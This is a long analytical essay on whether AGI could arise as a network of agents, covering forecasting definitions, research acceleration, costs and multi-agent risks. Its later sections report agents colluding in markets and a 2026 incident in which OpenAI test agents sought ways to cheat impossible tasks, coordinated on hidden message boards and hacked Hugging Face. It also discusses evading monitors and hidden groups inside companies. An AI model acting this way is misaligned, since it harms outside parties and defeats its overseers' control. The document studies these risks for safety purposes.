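A planet-wide system, such as the super-brain that Heylighen and Bollen proposed, needs no new kind of component, but its parts have to wait for signals from one another. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. The table gives the delays from distance alone. Indirect cable routes and network equipment add further delay.

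| Distance | One way | Round trip | Operations one Rubin chip could do while waiting for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres, across a data centre | 0.0005 ms | 0.001 ms | $4\times10^{9}$ |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 10 ms | $4\times10^{13}$ |
| 20,000 km, the far side of the Earth | 100 ms | 200 ms | $8\times10^{14}$ |

People take about 200 milliseconds to press a button after seeing a light, so a planet-wide system could exchange messages on a human timescale. But a signal crosses the brain in very roughly 10 to 30 milliseconds, so distant brain regions can complete several exchanges in that time.

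The effect of the delay depends on how often the parts need to communicate. A language model usually produces one token at a time, each depending on the last. If half of its layers were on the far side of the Earth, every token would need a 200-millisecond round trip, and the model could produce no more than five tokens per second for each user. If two agents each ran a complete model and worked for ten minutes between messages, they would spend only about 0.03% of their time waiting. Delay therefore favours a collective of complete agents over a single mind spread across the planet.

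Training over long distances is harder because the chips have to exchange so much data. In ordinary training, many chips process different examples and average their proposed changes to the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of changes in 16-bit numbers is 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes about a hundredth of a second over Rubin's fastest links, but 160 seconds over a one-gigabit Internet connection.

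DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In a test with eight groups of chips, it performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. With that reduction, the 160-second transfer would add about a third of a second per step.

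Developers have since used similar methods on larger models. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers across three continents. Covenant-72B (2026), which had 72 billion parameters, was trained over the Internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training took about $5\times10^{23}$ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

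Large companies can train a model across several data centres because they have fast private links between their sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way. Training at distant sites is therefore practical, but it still produces one model, which can then run in a single building.

### What a new medium would change

Carlsmith's figures suggest that hardware for AGI may have existed for years. In 2020, ten of NVIDIA's V100 chips, at about $10,000 each, could together perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, his central estimate for the brain, but nobody knew how to write or train software that could use them to do what a brain does. Even if the true requirement is 100 times higher, 25 Rubin chips would meet it. No alternative medium has yet shown an ability that digital computers lack, so there is little reason to think AGI needs one.

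A more energy-efficient medium would matter most for large collectives. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one Rubin chip costs about 25 cents an hour, so cutting its power to the brain's 20 watts would save little on a single AGI. For a million AGIs with one chip each, the same cut would reduce the power needed from 2.5 gigawatts to 20 megawatts. But if the more efficient medium were living neurons, or analog chips whose training is fitted to each chip's physical variations, a developer couldn't train one AGI and copy it a million times. Each AGI would need its own training, which could cost more than the electricity saved.

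## What a collective route would do to AGI timelines

The hardware for AGI may already exist, so the date depends mostly on software, and also on what forecasters agree to count as AGI. A network of specialised agents that does everything a person does at a desk could still fail to meet the criteria of one of the best-known forecasting questions, but it would meet the definitions used in other surveys as soon as it worked.

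### What forecasters have to predict

*When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on the prediction-pooling website Metaculus, defines AGI as "a single unified software system" that can pass four tests, all easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must converse well enough to pass a form of Turing test and win the Loebner Silver Prize. It must score at least 90% on questions that require common sense to interpret ambiguous pronouns, and match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

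By "unified", Metaculus means the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game. A patchwork might manage that, since its orchestrator could ask the relevant specialist and pass on the answer. But Metaculus also rules out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like these, which is a fair description of a patchwork. A network of copies of one general model would probably pass, but the model could probably also pass by itself. The question's author and two experts he chooses vote on disputed cases.

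The research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. Its 2022 survey form defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" excludes human help, but the definition doesn't require the machines to form one system. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Those machines wouldn't have to be connected, so a robot plumber and a separate program for tax law would each count.

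The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A network that one company sold as a single product would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether an economy of separately owned agents would.

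| Forecast | Would a network of specialists count? | Latest median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | No | August 2028 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Yes | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | If it counts as one commercial system | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Yes, even if unconnected | 2098 |

Superforecasters are generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group considers 80% likely.

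### How much of the difference is wording

The question that excludes a patchwork has the earliest date, but the other questions set much harder standards in other ways, so the dates don't show that forecasters expect single systems to reach AGI first. AI Impacts includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas Metaculus requires passing four tests, with no limit on cost. To learn what forecasters think about collectives, someone would have to ask them about the same tests twice, once with the word "unified" and once without it.

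AI Impacts' survey comes closer to separating wording from opinion, because different participants answered each of its two questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median date for machines being able to do every task was 2042, and the median for every occupation was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the second date was 56 years later. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording account for some of it.

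Changes of opinion have moved the date less than that. The median date for every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey, a shift of 19 years. On the Forecasting Research Institute's question, the medians of experts and superforecasters differ by three years. Individual experts can disagree much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

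A median also leaves out a great deal of uncertainty. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead. It pools the answers about tasks and occupations and gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The AI Impacts survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is also old for such a fast-moving field. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied. Researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its sample.

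A smaller poll from October 2026 used an easier definition: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers thought such a system already existed, and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The poll differs from AI Impacts' survey in date, participants and definition, so it can't show which difference led to the earlier answers.

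The Metaculus date has moved the other way. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the same question under a newer title, had a median of April 2027 at the end of August 2025. The median was October 2027 two months later, and August 2028 in Metaculus' list of AGI questions by late July 2026. Models improved a great deal during those 11 months, yet the median slipped by 16 months. One possible reason is that the question depends on somebody running four rather old tests on one system, or on a developer credibly claiming that its system would pass them. A forecaster can believe that such a system exists and still expect a long wait before either happens.

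### How large a head start a network could have

Suppose that model $m$ becomes good enough at skill $k$ on date $t_{mk}$. A single model is general once it has every skill, so the first single-system AGI arrives on

$$T_{\text{single}}=\min_m\,\max_k\,t_{mk}$$

A network only needs one member with each skill. If connecting the members takes a further time $d$, the network becomes general on

$$T_{\text{network}}=\max_k\,\min_m\,t_{mk}+d$$

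If $d$ is zero, the network arrives no later than the single model. In the invented dates below, it arrives two years earlier.

| | Software | Legal work | Medical images | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2027 | 2030 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Model B | 2030 | 2028 | 2032 | 2032 |
| Model C | 2031 | 2032 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Network | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 |

The network has a lead because model C learns early the skill that model A learns last. If C had also needed until 2031 to read medical images, the network would have had no lead. The developer of A could also see what C can do and train A to do it, which would bring A's date forward.

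*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the lead would be short. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. Ability rose gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, though only at a minimally sufficient quality. Such broad progress tends to raise a model's skills together, so a network has fewer gaps to fill. However, the study covers only text tasks that language models can attempt, and larger gaps may remain elsewhere.

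A better orchestrator could shorten $d$ suddenly. Training a frontier model takes months and many chips, which gives outsiders some warning. An orchestrator is software, so an update could reach every connected agent within a day. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved greatly at coding without a new model, which shows how much the surrounding software can matter. A forecast based on trends in computation would miss a jump like this. But the same kind of improvement can also help a single agent, and then the network gains no lead from it.

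### Why it could come later, or without a date

If connecting the network in the example took three years, it would become general in 2032, a year after model A. This wouldn't delay AGI, because model A would still be general in 2031. A slow network would delay AGI only if companies moved money and researchers to it from work that would have produced a general model sooner. Integration time matters much more to somebody who expects single models to stall, since the network would then be the only route left.

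For that forecaster, people may be the slow part. Firms have to decide which agents may see their records, who pays for mistakes and which jobs to reorganise. Even AI companies are still adapting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing every wait would make those sessions up to five times faster, but people would lose those chances to check the work or change its direction.

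If a network gradually became AGI, forecasters might not be able to agree on when it arrived. Metaculus uses the day when somebody first publicly describes the successful system, but an unplanned network might never get such a description. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. That method could cover an unplanned network, but it would give the date when experts changed their minds, perhaps well after the network had become general.

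### How more agents speed up AI research

Collectives could make AGI arrive sooner even if the first AGI is a single model, because groups of less general agents can help build that model. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) made the related point that AI research could accelerate substantially before anyone fully automates it.

Economists often model the pace of research as proportional to $N^{\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda$ is usually between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so $\lambda$ is lower.

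| Increase in researchers | Pace if $\lambda=0.4$ | Pace if $\lambda=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 1,000 times | 16 times | 126 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 251 times | 15,849 times |

The value of $\lambda$ for AI agents is still a guess. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might advance used 0.7, an assumption about research in general rather than a measurement of agents. The thousandth copy of a model is as good as the first, whereas a company that hires a thousand more people may have to accept weaker candidates. This difference would raise $\lambda$ for agents, but copies also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower it.

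Making agents faster avoids some of this duplication. If a developer can run either 1,000 agents at normal speed or 100 agents at ten times that speed, then with $\lambda=0.4$ the 1,000 agents work at about 16 times the pace of one normal agent, and the 100 faster agents at $10\times100^{0.4}$, or about 63 times. This is a reason to expect developers to use some of their extra computation to speed up agents, even though reports of automated research usually give the number of agents.

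A higher pace of research also doesn't guarantee proportionally faster improvement in AI, because easy ideas tend to run out. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, and let $\beta$ measure how quickly further gains become harder. Its growth rate is then

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=c\,N^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

for some constant $c$. If more efficient software lets a company run proportionally more agents on the same chips, $N$ grows in line with $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows if it is smaller. With $\lambda=0.4$, each doubling of efficiency can make the next gain at most $2^{0.4}$, or about 1.3, times harder before progress starts to slow.

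Agents also need computation for experiments. If half of a project's time goes into thinking and writing code and half into waiting for experiments, making the first half 16 times faster speeds up the whole project only 1.9 times. The limit is 2 times, however many agents join. Agents could partly get around this by choosing better or smaller experiments.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far researchers' effort can substitute for computation, using data from four leading AI developers. One version of their model suggested that the two are good substitutes. Another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier models, suggested that researchers can do little without more computation. A large collective could accelerate research much more if the first version is right, but the data could not settle which one is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists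 two other obstacles to faster research: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, $N$ would be 6.7 times as large as without agents, and $\lambda=0.4$ would give about 2.1 times the pace. They also cite a METR assessment from the same month that found Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI was likely contributing to the speedup.

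The similarity between 2.1 and "about twice" only weakly supports the model. The figures come from different companies, agents' workdays may be worth much less than people's, and other inputs such as spending could also have raised Anthropic's pace. Even so, METR's finding suggests that some acceleration has already occurred while people are still involved in the work.

Forecasters disagree about how far this will go. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave a median of 8%, which rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based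 on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. Company researchers see more of the latest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

Some recent forecasts are much bolder. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect that between 2027 and 2028, AI agents will develop their own successors without human involvement. They also cite a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is an acceleration in which AI compresses years of progress into months. Such forecasts depend heavily on the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and on how much experiments limit the work.

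### More computation and costlier agents

The number of agents could increase 1,000-fold in three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and developers use all the growth to run more agents of today's kind. The estimate combines cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms, each of which is uncertain. They also mention research that found algorithms improving twice as fast as they assume, which would raise the growth in effective compute to more than 22-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year.

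They use a slightly lower figure, a factor of 4 per year, to estimate how quickly the cost of today's work will fall. A job that costs a billion dollars in computation now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But developers will also want better models, which may need more computation per agent. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year and each frontier agent came to need three times as much of it, a company could run only 3.3 times as many agents.

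There is some evidence that frontier agents are becoming more expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to estimate agents' hourly cost. He divided the cost of an agent's attempt at a task by the time a skilled person would need. At the task length where each model's rate was lowest, the rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 40 dollars for OpenAI's o3, compared with about 120 dollars for a human software engineer.

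Agents' hourly cost rises steeply as they approach the limit of what they can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that agents' practical use would fall further behind the most impressive results.

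Ord called his evidence moderate, because it came from a small selection of models and the prices for OpenAI's models may have been several times too high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mainly answers a different article by Ord, but it raises a further problem with this one. Ord compared only models that were among the best at release, so his analysis could not show how quickly a given ability becomes cheaper afterwards. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems. In December, another needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much overall.

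Epoch AI adds that this decline could slow, because very small models may never be good agents. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable the cheaper models are, since these can be more brittle in ordinary use.

Both could be right, because Ord describes the price of an ability when it first appears and Epoch AI describes its price later. How much this difference matters to an AGI forecast depends on how the forecast defines AGI. Suppose the first system able to do all the work costs 100 times as much as people. It could meet Metaculus's definition immediately. If its cost then fell at Epoch AI's rates, it would reach the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times human cost in 1.3 to 1.9 years and match human cost in 2 to 2.9 years. AI Impacts requires machines to cost less than people.

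Running many agents is an obvious way to get an early result by spending a lot of money. If a team of agents needed 100 times as much computation as people expect to pay for, falling prices would make it affordable in two or three years. But by then better single models might do the same work for less.

### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long those tasks take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software, and METR reports horizons for success rates of both 50% and 80%. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, or that it can do a whole day of somebody's job.

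METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. Pistillo and colleagues give a doubling time of roughly four months.

Expert forecasts have lagged behind this trend. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the best 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from about three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which is five or six months at Pistillo and colleagues' rate and less than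 ten months at the old one. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the institute's AGI dates come from the same panel, so those dates could also be too late.

Time horizons are much less informative about collectives. METR runs each model in a harness, gives it enough computation for its performance to level off, and reports the result as a property of that model. A harness can start extra copies of a model, so it isn't always clear whether a system is one agent or a team. But METR doesn't publish separate horizons for teams, and it compares models with one skilled person working alone.

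For work that divides well, a single agent's horizon can greatly understate what a group can finish. Suppose a 16-hour project consists of 16 separate one-hour jobs, and agents succeed at each 98% of the time. They would complete the project 72% of the time, even if none of them could keep track of a problem for more than an hour. The translation of Bun was a much larger project of this kind. It would have taken a small team about a year, but it doesn't show that the model had a one-year horizon, because Sumner supervised the work and the agents could test each piece. The same agents might fail every time on a 16-hour problem that can't be divided.

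Researchers could compare a single agent with a team by testing each on METR's tasks with the same total budget. Without such a comparison, a forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon is predicting when a single system will become capable enough, and could miss a network that reached that level first.

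## What changes in the risks

If a network became general and nobody noticed, that would be a problem for safety as well as for forecasting. Developers mostly test models one at a time, so they could approve every model in a network and never examine the network itself. But people disagree about whether a collective would be more dangerous than a single AGI, and there are several arguments that it would be safer.

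### Reasons to expect a collective to be safer

Many arguments that AGI is dangerous assume a system with broad, long-term goals. Such a system would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Drexler's bounded services don't need such goals, since each works with limited time and resources and then stops. He also thought people could have AI systems check one another. To prevent collusion, people could choose systems that differ in training, knowledge and role, and limit contact between them.

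In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) compares a group of similar AGIs, each general by itself, with a single AGI that could do as much intellectual work as the whole group. The group's members would have to exchange information in a common language, which people might be able to read, whereas modules trained together inside a single AGI could develop their own way of communicating. The members might also have conflicting goals, which would make the group less single-minded. Tomašev and colleagues add that people can record and regulate what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside a model.

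Ngo also saw disadvantages. When a group fails, it is hard to tell which member's behaviour to change. If one member starts learning a new skill and gets in the others' way, the whole group scores worse, and training may teach that member to stop trying. Competition between members could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour. He concluded that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members, and that it isn't clear which kind of AGI is preferable if both are trained the same way.

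In the comments on the essay, Donald Hobson pointed out that members with limited bandwidth would have a reason to compress their messages, and a well-compressed message looks like random noise. Wei Dai objected to the word "safer". He thought most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe for many separate reasons, so making one less goal-directed would achieve little by itself. Ngo thought only a few of those reasons had received enough scrutiny to be taken seriously, and that the main ones depended on properties such as goal-directedness.

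### How safe members can form an unsafe group

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which a group can fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

The agents that translated Bun miscoordinated when they discarded one another's unsaved work, and a simple rule solved the problem.

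Conflict is harder to fix. If a drug is running short, every hospital's purchasing agent might order three months' supply in case the shortage gets worse. Each agent would be serving its own hospital faithfully, but together they would empty the warehouses. They could do this even if they understood one another perfectly. Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each agent with its owner can't prevent conflict when the owners' interests differ.

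Firms can collude without an agreement. Suppose two firms can both sell the same two products. The price of each product is 100 minus the number of units of it on sale, and production costs nothing. If the firms compete, each does best by selling about 33 units of each product at a price of about 33, and earns about 2,222. If each firm leaves one product to the other, it sells 50 units at a price of 50 and earns 2,500. Both firms earn 12.5% more, while customers pay 50% more per unit and get fewer goods.

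Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested six pairings of language-model agents in a repeated market of this type. Three of the pairings combined different models. With no rules beyond the market's own incentives, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs. Earlier experiments had found that agents in such markets divide the products between themselves without communicating directly or being told to collude.

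Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, call this "agentic alignment drift", in which agents that seem aligned when tested alone can settle into harmful cooperation once they interact. Auditing either firm's agent by itself would not reveal the problem.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: agents with private information can mislead one another or bargain badly.
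- Network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections can greatly change the group's behaviour.
- Selection pressures: training or competition can favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents that can't make believable promises may miss deals that would benefit everyone.
- Emergent agency: harmless parts can combine into a system with new abilities or goals.
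- Multi-agent security: groups create new ways to attack and new weaknesses to exploit.

These factors overlap, and some also affect groups of people. Emergent agency is closest to the patchwork claim. Two of the researchers behind this list, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, also co-wrote the DeepMind paper on patchwork AGI, so the two papers are not independent warnings.

### Who would notice, and who would be responsible

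The developer of a single AGI can test it before release, add safeguards and delay the launch. If a patchwork formed from agents that many companies had already released, nobody could do this for the whole patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues therefore worry most about patchworks that nobody planned.

They also warn of the "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contribute to an outcome that nobody can say who is responsible. Suppose a financial report gives a false revenue figure and an investor loses money. A search agent found an outdated filing, a second agent copied its revenue figure correctly, a third used the figure in an analysis, and an orchestrator wrote the summary. If each agent belongs to a different company, each company can blame another.

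Company law offers a partial solution, because a court can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar legal structures for groups of agents. This should work when the agents belong to one organisation, but in an open market there is no single firm to sue. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest tying every agent to a verified legal owner. A court would then know whom to question, but it would still have to decide how to divide the blame.

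### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that could arise even if no AI disobeys anyone. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over these roles.

A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies instead of wages can ignore its citizens' demands, like some oil-rich states. If it then weakens their political rights, they have less power to resist the next change. Companies that no longer need workers may lobby for the same policies, so people's loss of influence in the economy could speed up their loss of influence in politics.

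One reply is that people would still own the AI companies and vote, and could ask loyal AI advisers to warn them. That could work if people acted on the advice early enough. But property and votes are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them, and a country or company that slowed down to keep people involved could fall behind its competitors. Another is that societies already support many people who don't work, such as pensioners, but those people live among workers and taxpayers whom the state still needs. Neither side has much direct evidence, because no society has yet been able to do without most people's labour.

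This danger doesn't depend on whether AGI is one system or many. But it makes Drexler's model less reassuring, because an economy of bounded, obedient services could still leave people with little influence.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how the agents came to cooperate.

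OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. By mistake, many of the tasks were impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents noticed traces of others, and one set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

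The agents divided the work among themselves. One became a leading coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed signals for claiming a job, vetoing a plan or telling others to stop. METR found that the agents sometimes coordinated badly or came into conflict, so the phrase "sprawling hierarchy" in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) may make the result sound more orderly than it was.

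METR thinks the group did some things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Some experiments risked ending the run of the agent that tried them, so a lone agent might never have been able to use the results. In the group, agents took these risks, sometimes after heavy pressure to volunteer, and left what they learned for the others.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that agents often helped one another even when it did nothing for their own tasks. She was one of the investigators but wrote in a personal capacity. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, by contrast, some models withheld help even though giving it would not have disadvantaged them. Nobody planned the cooperation at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's training may have made the agents more inclined to cooperate, which could explain part of the difference.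 A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, though METR did not investigate this.

The whole effort also seems to have been based on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. The agents did not correct this error in more than 70,000 messages and files. Errors may go uncorrected in any group whose members tend to make the same mistakes.

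According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face while it was happening. METR reports that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A large group of agents can therefore form and act without its developer noticing, even on the developer's own computers.

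OpenAI set the dates METR's account could cover and could remove non-public information. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The agents made mistakes, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the attack was.

To Cotra, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. The percentage is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure progress towards a takeover, and the later steps depend on the company repeatedly failing to notice. One commenter suggested that the agents were just trying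 very hard to complete their tasks. That could be true without making them much safer, since the same effort led them to break into another company.

### What copies of one model can show

About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their tasks came from the same test, and many had the same reason to fool the same scoring program. None represented an owner who would lose money if another agent succeeded.

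An economy of agents would be very different from a group of near-identical ones. A supplier's agent would negotiate for a high price and a customer's agent for a low one. Different companies would build the agents, and the agents' owners would have secrets to keep from one another. The readiness of near-identical agents to help one another is therefore weak evidence about whether these agents would do the same.

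Mixed groups are not necessarily safe. Half of the pairings in the market experiment combined different models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' pooled result doesn't show how much mixing reduced collusion, but it gives no reason to think diversity alone prevents it. Owners with competing interests also make conflict more likely.

The incident is more informative about a company that runs thousands of copies of its own model, as Anthropic does. It is also relevant to both arguments for the safety of collectives. Every agent had a bounded task, yet together they pursued a project that lasted days and went far beyond those tasks. Drexler could fairly reply that they were general-purpose models and lacked the diversity he recommended. As Ngo had hoped, the agents left messages that investigators could study, but METR found many of the messages hard to understand without extensive context. Readable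 messages are also of little use during an attack if nobody knows they exist.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for an economy of agents, so that one layer may stop what another misses. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the failures were independent, one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. But if one attack in 100 exploited a weakness that all the layers shared, roughly one in 100 would succeed. AI monitors built on the same model as the agents they watch could create such a weakness. METR faced a version of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate a group that included GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied.

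The first layer is market design. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment and connect to the outside world only through monitored channels. They might have to deposit money that they would lose if they caused harm, and "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading after a sudden surge in activity. The simulated market in Holos and the collusion experiment tested small parts of this layer. The Hugging Face incident accidentally tested isolation, and the isolation failed.

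Even a well-built market would face what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Agents are useful because they can affect the world, and every channel they use to do so could also let something dangerous out. Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents could lose customers to careless ones unless buyers paid extra for certified safety.

The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting manipulation and stopping on command. Researchers have tested this layer the most, because it resembles ordinary work on single models. Stopping one agent may achieve little if it has already passed work to others, so Tomašev and colleagues would also require systems that track and stop the delegated work. They acknowledge that complete containment may be impossible. Even agents that pass every individual test can collude.

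The third layer is monitoring. Software would look for sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do, or for clusters of agents that start to work as a stable unit. Human overseers could intervene, and investigators would have tools to reconstruct what went wrong. METR showed that reconstruction is possible. In six days at OpenAI, it obtained records that it believes cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. But one company held nearly all of those records, and the attack was already over. Tomašev and colleagues report no test of a system that detects general ability emerging across a network.

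Agents could learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds secret and changing them. They also expect the volume of activity to overwhelm human checkers and warn that capable agents might manipulate the checkers.

The fourth layer is regulation, including liability, insurance, technical standards, international agreements and limits on how much computing power one group can accumulate. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Other industries have long used these tools, but nobody has shown that they work for agent collectives. Enforcing them would require a central authority, which a company, a government or the patchwork itself might capture. Tomašev and colleagues raise most of these doubts themselves and say that many of their measures still need development.

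### Institutions for agents

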